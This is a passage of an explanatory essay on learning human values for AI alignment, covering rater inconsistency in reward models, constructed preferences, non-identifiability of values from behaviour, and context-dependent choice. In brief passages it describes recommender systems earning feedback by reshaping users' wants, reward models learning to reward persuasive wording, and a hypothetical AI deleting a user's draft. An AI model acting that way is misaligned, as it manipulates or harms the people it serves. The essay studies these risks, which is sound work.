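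Consistency doesn't guarantee that two raters are judging the same thing, either. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeated-question test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values.

### Why removing raters changed the verdicts

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, so removing them raises the average. Removing them would have little effect if they were as likely to score too high as too low. Suppose three of seven raters call a prompt harmful and four do not. If two of those four are inconsistent and we remove them, the majority changes from "not harmful" to "harmful". When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

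They also write in their summary that removing these raters moved mean scores by 13.2 points. In the analysis, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the mean scores of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves gave the same number of scores, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because a test of consistency may favor strict raters whether or not they think carefully. A rater who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

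### Weak preferences and clear cases

Defenders of the usual methods can reply that random utility models are designed to handle inconsistency. If a rater picks answer A over answer B in 75 percent of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and the formula used in reward models scores A about 1.1 points higher than B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. A rater may give more weight to balance on one day and directness on another, and both are legitimate considerations.

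They object that the model treats two other cases the same way. A rater with no preference may click at random, and a rater who responds to wording or order may favor A for reasons unrelated to its quality. Random clicking only narrows the gap between two scores, but if raters respond to wording, the reward model may learn to reward the wording.

Many judgments probably don't have this problem. The students rarely changed their minds about lotteries when one was clearly better, and the kidney judgments were most stable when nearly every feature favored the same patient. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that raters are likely to have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. The problem is greatest for answers about politics, harm or personal advice, where a developer most needs to know what people value.

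### Asking for reasons

If people form preferences when someone asks about them, how the question is asked helps determine the answer. Slovic discusses surveys in which people say how much they would pay to protect a wetland or improve air quality. In one experiment, 41 percent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. He and two colleagues had argued that survey designers should act as architects rather than archaeologists, helping people consider each part of the question separately and then combine the parts, instead of trying to uncover a dollar value that already exists.

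*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people form preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not the basic thing an AI system should learn. Suppose Mara prefers one answer because it is more honest. Her choice alone doesn't show what she would want from an answer on another subject. An AI system would have a better chance of getting the next case right if it understood honesty and knew that this was her reason.

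They suggest modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, then tries to weigh the standards against each other, and then acts. The second stage can fail. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank these options, yet not regard them as equally good. A reward model can't represent this because it gives each option a single number, so one option must score higher or the two must score the same.

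Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward still works for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For a general assistant, they would replace the goal of satisfying a user's preferences with standards for what a good assistant does, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

This would make AI systems depend less on what a rater happens to think at the time. But people would still have to decide what honesty requires in a particular case, or when an assistant should refuse a request, and those judgments may also vary with the wording. The participants in the kidney study were already weighing explicit features, and many still changed their answers. Agreed standards would help most if people's judgments about them are more stable than their judgments about individual answers. These experiments did not test whether that is so.

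### When the system helps form the preference

An AI system that talks to someone every day may also change what that person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that asking for feedback is itself an intervention. It cites evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. A rater who becomes more consistent over time may therefore be forming a preference rather than revealing one.

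In a randomized study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. If a recommendation system can influence what people care about, it can get good feedback either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want.

This makes it unclear which preferences the system should satisfy. Suppose Mara scores a quiet evening at 7 and an evening of online videos at 4. After a month of recommended videos, she would score the videos at 9 and the quiet evening at 3. The system should leave her alone if it goes by her present scores, but it should recommend the videos if it goes by her later ones.

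Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which requires a system's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. The rule would keep the assistant from recommending the videos, and also from encouraging Mara to take piano lessons that she dislikes the idea of now but would later be glad she took. Under such a rule, the system might often have to do nothing.

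Kanwal and Tran would allow some influence within limits. For example, a system should not increase the conflict between someone's immediate wants and her long-term commitments, and she should still approve of how things went when she looks back. Her later approval is not enough, because a system could secure it by changing Mara's preferences thoroughly enough. They therefore also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. To apply any of these limits, a developer would have to estimate Mara's preferences and beliefs from her behavior and feedback, which the system may already have influenced.

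## The case that behavior cannot separate values from mistakes

Suppose Mara does have fixed values, and we know what she would do in every situation she could face. Watching her longer would teach us nothing new. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we still couldn't infer her values, because different values combined with different mistakes can produce the same behavior.

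Prediction alone isn't enough to help Mara, because an assistant that copies her also copies her mistakes. It isn't enough for policy either. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a new tax on financial trades. Investors' response to the tax would depend on their preferences, so we can't predict it just from how they trade today.

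### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a planner and a reward function. The *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each state of the world. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, a complete rule for what to do in each state. The planner includes everything that affects how a person acts on what they want, including skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair fits a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π.

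Suppose Mara always takes tea on cool days and juice on hot days. At least three pairs fit:

| What Mara wants | How she chooses | What to bring her on a cool day |
|---|---|---|
| Tea on cool days, juice on hot days | Takes the drink she values most | Tea |
| Anything but tea on cool days, anything but juice on hot days | Takes the drink she values least | Anything but tea |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | It makes no difference |

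All three predict every drink she will ever order, but an assistant that believed the second would never bring her what she orders.

These pairs are only the simplest examples. For any reward function, some planner produces Mara's policy by ignoring the reward and outputting what she does. Her behavior therefore can't rule out any reward function. (Hausman made a similar point about attention.) Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems* because they show that no method of inference works without assumptions.

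Caution can't guarantee the assistant a small loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose it has to bring Mara tea or coffee, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst mistake is to bring a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. If the assistant tosses a coin, her average loss is at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

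### Why simple explanations don't help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that preferring simple theories doesn't let us choose the ordinary Mara over the backwards one.

Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits Mara gives back her whole policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each pair in the table takes only a line or two of code to build from the policy. The first, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation of her behavior can be.

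The first pair sounds sensible, but it treats everything Mara does as exactly what she wanted. If she misreads the board and orders decaf, it counts decaf as her favorite drink that day. A realistic account has to record which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's values would have to say how much the digits changed what that person would pay for each item. The person's policy doesn't contain that information, so the account is probably longer than the pairs in the table, and a preference for simplicity would count against it.

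This last step is a conjecture. They support it by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational and how long philosophers have failed to find a formula for it. If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity would produce a tie instead of favoring the wrong answer. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a realistic account from its opposite. Adding a minus sign to both the reward and the planner turns any pair into one with the opposite values, and the two signs cancel in her behavior.

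The proofs assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of Mara is one character long, but only if they already knew that account. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody could deduce from observation alone. One example is that people generally try to get what they want.

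They illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confidence that he must hold the one hand that beats hers. Her goals in the two cases are opposite.

Most of us would settle this by watching Alice on another occasion, when she knows Bob's cards, which assumes that she plays sensibly when she knows them and that she wants the same thing both times. Looking at how she reasons could also help. If her reasoning were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances, provided we knew what each variable stood for. Working out what the corresponding parts of a human brain represent is a hard problem of its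 own.

The same uncertainty applies when a system influences someone. If Mara buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, her purchase fits both a pair in which she now wants the product and a pair in which the advertisement made her worse at getting what she wants.

### When the agent is known to be optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity, which experiments can largely remove. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the observer knows the agent is optimal, and distinguish two reasons why the agent's reward remains uncertain.

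One is *representational*. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the unit affects no decision. Amin and Singh treat these as the same reward function written in two ways. They also set aside an agent with the same reward everywhere, since any behavior would be optimal for it.

The other is *experimental*, meaning that a particular environment may not reveal the difference between two rewards that really are different. Suppose we know that tea is Mara's favorite drink and juice her least favorite, so we can score them 1 and 0. Coffee is somewhere in between, and we can't find out where if she only chooses among the three drinks. But we can offer her a choice between coffee and a machine that gives tea with probability p and juice otherwise. If she maximizes her average reward, she picks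 the machine whenever p is greater than coffee's score. If we start with p at one half and then keep setting it to the middle of the remaining range, each choice halves that range, and after seven choices we know the score to within 1/128.

Amin and Singh's experiment works because no situation occurs twice. They prove that an observer who can set up any environment over a fixed set of states and actions needs only a logarithmic number of environments to learn everything about the reward except its scale and an additive constant.

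The result depends on the observer controlling the environment. If someone else owns the machine and it only ever runs at 30 or 60 percent, Mara may refuse it at 30 and use it at 60, and we will learn only that coffee scores between 0.3 and 0.6. When the observer is limited to a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh's method for choosing which to try gets close to the most information possible, but several rewards may still fit the observed behavior.

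It also depends on knowing that Mara is optimal. Suppose coffee's true score is 0.7, but she is overconfident, and a 49 percent chance feels to her like 70 percent. She will start using the machine at 49 percent, so we will score coffee at 0.49. Testing more settings would only make us more certain of the wrong number, because she misjudges her chances every time. And if she were the backwards Mara, we would have ranked tea and juice the wrong way round from the start.

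### What the standard models leave open

In practice, researchers assume a particular planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the three most common ones:

- An *optimal* agent always takes the best action.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes better actions more often, by the same formula as the Luce rule, with an action's score equal to the total reward it can lead to.
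- A *maximum causal entropy* agent balances reward against keeping its behavior unpredictable.

Future rewards count for less than present ones, by a *discount factor* for each step of delay.

Suppose Mara can drink tea in the office kitchen now, or walk to the café and drink tea there one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two sets of rewards lead to the same behavior:

| | She likes the café's tea | She likes the walk |
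|---|---|---|
| Walking to the café | 0 | 9 |
| Drinking tea at the café | 10 | 0 |
| Drinking tea in the kitchen | 8 | 8 |

If Mara likes the café's tea, going there is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she likes the walk, it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Either way the café beats the kitchen by one point, so she would go equally often even if her choices were noisy. This is *potential shaping*, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing how any two plans compare. Whether she likes the tea or the walk matters only if the situation changes. If the café starts closing at random half the time, she should stay in the office if she likes the tea but still go if she likes the walk.

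Actions with uncertain results create a second ambiguity. If a machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability, Mara's use of it shows how much she likes the two drinks on average, but not how much she likes each one.

Skalse and Abate prove that these two ambiguities are the only ones in both noisy models. They don't matter as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because every reward that fits the behavior ranks all possible policies in the same order. If either changes at all, the rankings are no longer guaranteed to match. Optimal behavior reveals less, because it shows which policy is best but usually not how the others rank, so we wouldn't know what to do for Mara when her first choice is unavailable. As with the Luce rule, we learn how much worse the other options are from her occasionally choosing them.

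### When the model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate then ask what happens if the assumed planner differs slightly from the real one. Some errors are harmless if we assume a Boltzmann planner, but none are if we assume an optimal one. If Mara is noisier than the Boltzmann model assumes, the inferred rewards will be too close together but in the right order. If we only need to know the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and takes the best one most often.

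Other errors can be serious even when tiny. Suppose Mara's discount factor is 0.9, but we assume 0.91. We could then explain her behavior by a reward of −891.9 for the walk and 990 for the café's tea, because −891.9 + 0.91 × 990 = 9. With her real discount factor, those rewards would make the trip worth −0.9, so she should never leave the office. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three models, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a roughly correct reward. The same is true of errors about how actions lead to results.

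These are worst cases. If we had required every reward to be between −10 and 10, the trip's value in this example would have been wrong by at most 0.1. A similar theorem covers small errors in measuring the behavior itself, but its proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. Someone who takes tea 50.1 percent of the time looks almost the same as someone who takes it 49.9 percent of the time, although their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate accept that such rewards are unlikely. They also cite experiments in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Inference may therefore still work in practice, but a developer can't assume that a nearly correct model of people gives nearly correct values.

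### The same problem in econometrics

Econometricians found the same ambiguity in *dynamic discrete choice*, which infers payoffs from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust explain that its standard model is nearly identical to maximum causal entropy, although the noise has a different meaning. In the econometric model, Mara always takes the best action, but only she can see some of what makes it best.

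As in Rawat's engine example, choices reveal only differences between the rewards of actions available in the same state. With 100 states and three actions in each, there are 300 unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities provide only 200 independent numbers. Economists usually supply the other 100 by assuming the reward of one action in every state, which Rawat and Rust warn is "far from innocuous". For example, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always fits the behavior exactly. But a person's reward for walking to a café would then include the pleasure of the tea she expects to drink there, so it would be wrong as soon as the café changed its hours.

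More data of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that rewards for actions remain ambiguous up to potential shaping however rich the data are. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity if they have a good reason to assume a particular reward. For example, in a 2026 study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, readers could stop at any chapter, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that data from a second environment with sufficiently different dynamics can also determine the rewards up to a constant.

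All of this takes the planner as given. Economists typically assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the overconfident Mara violates it.

When economists know the reward, they can infer beliefs from behavior instead. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game. A 2025 study assumed this, placed some restrictions on the form the players' beliefs could take, and inferred from the direction of their serves how they thought each serve affected their chances of winning.

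Another option is to give up on finding one answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers every model of the world that an AI agent might have, given its behavior, and identifies the actions those models would allow. This can be enough to rule out a dangerous action, even if we never learn what the agent believes or wants.

### Learning someone's biases

If knowing the reward reveals the planner, we could study a person's biases on tasks where we know what she wants, then apply what we learn to tasks where we don't. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids seeking rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others were shortsighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, or overestimated or underestimated the risk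 of slipping. Each of these six types also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all.

A neural network learned how each type planned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method had no known rewards but started from a network trained to plan perfectly, and adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the possible reward someone would earn by pursuing the inferred one. They also tested how well each method predicted behavior after the walls of the grid had moved:

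| Method | Reward earned, average of all types | Actions predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 61% |
| Assume noisy planning | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting from perfect planning | 86% | 64% |
| Learn both, with no starting point | 3% | 72% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The method that made no assumption about the planner best predicted what people did, but it inferred almost nothing about what they wanted. A developer who chose among these methods by their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring values.

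The neural network used to learn the biases planned imperfectly, which reduced the reward it earned. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98 percent of the reward, compared with 87 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner also did better for most of the biased types without noise. However, it was built on the assumption that people never act at random, and its score fell to about 9 percent for two of the noisy types.

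The approach assumes that a person plans the same way on both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different areas of life. The approach also assumes that we know what the person wants on the first set. If we assume a tennis player is trying to win when she is letting a friend win, we will infer the wrong biases.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume instead that mistakes fade. They study someone who is still learning to act well. She either ends up doing about as well on average as she could have in hindsight, or comes to behave like a Boltzmann-rational agent. They prove guarantees for some methods in these settings and show that guarantees are impossible in others. Neither assumption would cover a bias that experience doesn't correct.

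### Using what psychologists know

A developer could build in the biases that psychologists have measured instead of learning biases from scratch. A known bias can even make someone's values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues give the example of a person standing near a hole, with a reward on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behavior doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better.

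Correcting for a person's bias helps us infer her values only if we assume the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. But if we assume that she overvalues immediate rewards, we might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. An AI system acting on this conclusion could delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

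Some methods estimate a person's values and mistakes together. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes work by Gong and Zhang, who infer both a person's reward and her false beliefs about what her actions will lead to. They have to assume that false beliefs are the kind of mistake she makes.

Psychologists have also modeled how people infer each other's goals. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests these models as a benchmark for learned reward functions. They could supply the normative assumptions that people share. But they describe what an observer would conclude about Mara, so they would also reproduce any mistake that observers share.

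### Asking and correcting

Asking Mara about her choice doesn't by itself settle whether it was a mistake, because her answer is also behavior. If she takes coffee and later says she hadn't noticed the tea, most people would stop counting the coffee as evidence against her preferring tea. But the backwards Mara, who always does the opposite of what would serve her, would have said the same thing. To learn from the remark, we have to assume that what people say about their mistakes is more reliable than the choices they made. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

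*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind explicit. A robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations, in which people may have neglected some features of the task. It then directs their attention to the features it is still unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes that people were less careful about those features the first time but wanted the same thing both times. Goldin and Reck make the same assumption when they give people more time to decide. If people form their preferences when someone asks, the second set of demonstrations may reflect the question rather than a preference they already had.

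Reward models for language models include an assumption about the planner, since the usual formula treats a rater's mistakes as random. To correct for consistent mistakes, a developer could follow Shah and colleagues and include some questions with known answers. Suppose raters compare two equally correct and complete answers, one in a confident tone and one in a hesitant tone, and choose the confident one 73 percent of the time. In the formula, that rate corresponds to a one-point difference in reward, so the developer could subtract a point from every confident answer. This assumes that tone misleads raters equally on every subject and that nobody wants a confident tone for its own sake, though someone asking about a frightening diagnosis might.

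## Which differences between situations can be ignored?

Every method so far treats some different situations as alike, as when a developer makes the same correction for tone in answers about medicine and cooking. We can't learn which differences to ignore from choices alone, because a description detailed enough to distinguish every situation fits any record of choices. Assumptions about which differences to ignore must come from somewhere else, and the positions differ on where.

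### Consistent with what?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. In another, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain that the person invited learns something about the acquaintance from the longer menu.

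The guest and the visitor each switch between the original two options when a third appears, just as Mara switches from tea to coffee when the café adds juice, so all three violate WARP. But the guest is being polite, the visitor is being careful, and Mara may have overlooked the tea. We have to know what they were trying to do before we can call any of them inconsistent. A person can also satisfy WARP and still fail by her own standard, as a guest does if she wants to be polite but takes an apple both times.

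Bossert and Suzumura accept Sen's point but keep a test of rationality. They add a list of choices that a norm forbids, such as taking the apple when it is the only one. A person passes if some preference accounts for what she chooses among the permitted options. The guest passes, because when there is one apple, the norm permits her only to take nothing. But the list has to be based on something other than her choices. If we could write it after watching her, we could forbid everything she didn't choose, and anyone would pass.

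### When is it rational to care?

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for telling outcomes apart. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences form a circle, which disappears if we count staying home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

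*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen. We could remove this circle too by treating "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" and "Fiat instead of Renault" as different outcomes, but then no circle would count as irrational.

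Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice can make staying home worse, so Maurice's distinction counts. Herb's doesn't, because the availability of Volkswagen shares doesn't make Fiat shares a worse investment. By the same rule, Mara's tea on Monday and her tea on Tuesday are normally the same option, but tea made with the last tea bag may be a different one.

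The main objection to Broome's rule is that it puts a value judgment inside the theory of preference. On a common view, which philosophers trace to David Hume, no preference is irrational by itself, and rationality only rules out certain combinations of preferences. Broome's rule implies that some preferences are irrational on their own. He accepts this and concludes that the Humean view is untenable.

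Filipović adds that the rule is hard to apply. Suppose that if Maurice stayed home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. Does feeling silly make staying home a different outcome? That depends on whether the feeling makes staying home worse, which depends on whether he is right to care about it.

We could instead let the person's own interests decide which differences matter. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent. This makes Maurice rational, but Filipović points out that it also makes Herb rational, since the alternative on offer really does matter to him. He concludes that rules based on a person's own interests permit too much, and that any stricter rule needs a separate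 theory of what is worth caring about. He suggests keeping the coarse descriptions and accepting that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some domains.

Economists often avoid the problem by fixing the options in advance as bundles of goods. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that people also care about things like where they are choosing and what they leave for others, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent their values. He knows of no good solution.

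### Choosing by properties

Dietrich and List make the grouping of situations an explicit part of their model, so choices can provide evidence against the grouping. In their model, a person has one fixed ranking of bundles of properties, rather than of options, and the context determines which properties matter.

In a version of one of their examples, Mara is choosing fruit at a dinner party. She prefers bigger fruit, but taking the last fruit of its kind is rude, and she would rather take any smaller fruit than be rude. The smell of chocolate makes her forget her manners, so when the basket includes a chocolate-covered fruit, she chooses by size alone.

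| Basket | What counts | How she sees the fruit | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small apples, one big banana | Size and politeness | Apples small and polite, banana big | An apple |
| The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear | Size | Apples and pear small, banana big | The banana |

Her choices violate WARP, although her ranking of bundles never changed. We can use that ranking to predict her choices among fruits she has never seen. If the next basket has two small plums and one big mango, she should take a plum, because the plums and mango have the same properties as the apples and banana in the first basket.

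Dietrich and List call this a cautious prediction, because the new basket matches an old one on every property in the model. A bolder prediction needs a match only on the properties that count. If a basket has one small apple, one big banana and a small chocolate-covered pear, the apple is no longer a polite choice. But politeness doesn't count when there is chocolate, so we can still predict that she will take the banana. The boldest prediction also ignores any feature of the context that we have never seen change what counts. If we have only watched Mara at dinner, we would assume that she behaves the same way at lunch. We would be wrong if she relaxes her manners at lunch. We are less likely to make this mistake if we have watched her in many kinds of situations.

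The analyst has to assume that properties like "being this apple in this basket" don't count, or the model becomes trivial. Dietrich and List point out that all sciences rely on assumptions of this kind. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, some astronomers tried to save the theory by supposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, existed. A stubborn analyst can always save a model by adding similar assumptions, but they become harder to believe as they accumulate.

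Choices also don't show how the chocolate affected Mara. Perhaps it made her forget her manners. Or perhaps size, politeness and the presence of chocolate always count for her, and she sincerely thinks politeness matters less when there is chocolate. Dietrich and List prove that whenever a context seems to change what counts, the same choices also fit an explanation in which the same things always count, including features of the context. A host who wanted to do what Mara would approve of should discount her choice of the banana if she forgot her manners, but not if she sincerely thinks politeness matters less when there is chocolate.

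### If someone else were choosing

Bernheim and Rangel say that their method works wherever the analyst draws the line between options and conditions. Any line does give some ranking, but the ranking depends on the line. In the office kitchen, Mara takes coffee when one tea bag is left and tea when two are left. If the number of bags is a condition, her choices conflict and the drinks are unranked. If it is part of the option, taking one of two tea bags ranks above coffee, and coffee ranks above taking the last tea bag. Two analysts can use the method to see that they disagree because they drew the line in different places, but not to determine which of them is right.

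They suggest distinguishing features of an option from conditions of the choice by asking whether a feature would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its color is part of the option. Whether Mara chooses on Thursday or Friday is a condition, because a planner who chooses for her isn't in her position on either day.

By this test, the rudeness of taking the last tea bag is also a condition, since Mara isn't being rude if a colleague hands it to her. Her choices then leave tea and coffee unranked, even though Sen would see nothing inconsistent in them. This caution makes sense for an assistant that fetches her drinks, because her refusal to take the last bag doesn't show whether she would enjoy being given it.

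### A system that misreads the menu

An AI system groups situations by the features it represents. If a reward model computes the same features for two answers, it must give them the same score, even if the difference between them matters a lot to people. Dietrich and List write down the properties in their model, but nobody does this for a neural network, so developers have to test it to find out which situations it treats as alike.

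In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study a system that must interpret a menu before recommending something from it. A user might ask for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and get one from a political science journal, because the system understands "economics" more broadly than she does. She sees the recommendation but not how the system interpreted the menu.

They assume that the system has a fixed ranking and recommends the best option it thinks is available. It can misread menus, with one restriction. If a menu gains options, the system's reading of it can't lose any. Writing I(S) for its reading of menu S, this means that

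I(S) ⊆ I(T) whenever S ⊆ T.

Such a system can share Mara's ranking exactly and still recommend the wrong drink. Suppose both rank tea first, coffee second and juice last, but the system mistakes tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea:

| On the menu | What the system reads | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Coffee, juice | Coffee |
| Tea, juice | Coffee, tea | Tea |
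| Coffee, juice | Juice, tea | Tea |
| All three | All three | Tea |

The system passes every logical check. It never confuses two different menus, and it correctly works out which drinks two menus share and which drinks a menu lacks. Kops and Tsakas prove that a system passes these checks exactly when its only possible error is to swap labels in this way. Swapped labels therefore don't show up in the checks, but they can show up in the system's recommendations. It recommends coffee over tea from the first menu and tea over coffee from the last, which violates WARP. From the third menu, it recommends a drink that isn't on it.

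They also prove that recommendations satisfy WARP exactly when a fixed ranking and a correct reading of every menu can explain them. The proof assumes that every recommendation is on the menu. Without this assumption, a system that always recommended tea, even in cafés that had none, would satisfy WARP.

The test works once that condition is added. If coffee is the only drink and the system recommends it, the system must have read that menu as including coffee. The restriction on misreading then implies that it notices coffee on every longer menu that has it. The same is true of every other drink, so the system never overlooks a drink, and its choices reveal its full ranking.

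But the restriction rules out a common mistake: noticing an option on a short menu and missing it on a long one. If we allow this mistake and assume only that the system never imagines options that aren't there, we are back to Hausman's problem with unrestricted attention. Kops and Tsakas show that we can then infer nothing about the system's ranking from its choices.

The test also needs a recommendation from every menu, and someone has to decide beforehand which options each menu contains. If two people disagree about which papers count as economics, the same recommendations can pass the test under one person's classification and fail it under the other's.

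### Asking brief questions

We could also ask people which differences matter to them. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. A short question can bring others to mind by making someone imagine a situation and judge what would be better in it. He proposes learning a person's preferences from how she would react to many such questions. Each should be brief, and her reaction should be the one she would have if it were the first such question she had been asked in, say, a week. This gives the system less opportunity to change her values while learning them.

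Some of the questions would be about issues Mara has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. Others could be about a specific difference between situations, such as whether she would still want tea if it were the last bag, or if someone else had poured it for her.

The philosopher James Dreier proposed a similar test for Maurice in 1996. Maurice imagines choosing between staying home and mountaineering when cowardice is not at issue. If he would then stay home, his preferences are transitive after all. Filipović objects that Herb could pass such a test too, since he may sincerely prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen.

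Nobody could answer every possible question, so Armstrong would have the system estimate the missing answers. To do this, it has to decide which unasked questions resemble the ones it has asked, so it still needs a way to group situations. Armstrong says the questions would partly reveal hidden preferences and partly force people to choose. He also expects people's answers to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, especially on unfamiliar issues, but he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. For example, if Mara's answer depends on whether we say "the last bag" or "the only bag", we have found a difference that affects her answers and probably shouldn't.

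### Evidence for one grouping over another

Predictive success is one kind of evidence. We can group situations in two ways, fit a model to some of Mara's choices under each grouping, and see which model better predicts the rest. Dietrich and List expect explanations that match a person's real psychology to predict better in new contexts, because there is no reason to expect a coincidental fit to continue.

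However, a model can predict Mara's mistakes as well as her values. If she usually orders the first drink on the board, a model that includes the drinks' positions will predict her choices better than one that doesn't. Herb's choices may be perfectly predictable too.

Whether Mara endorses the grouping is also evidence. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know which properties they cared about better than they know what made them care. Mara may be able to tell us that she ignored politeness even if she doesn't realize that chocolate was the reason. We should therefore trust her more about which properties she cared about than about why she cared about them.

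Combining her choices with her own view separates cases that look the same in either one alone:

| Difference | Does it change what she takes? | Does she think it should? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the tea bag is the last one | Yes | Yes | As part of the option |
| Which drink the board lists first | Yes | No | As a frame |
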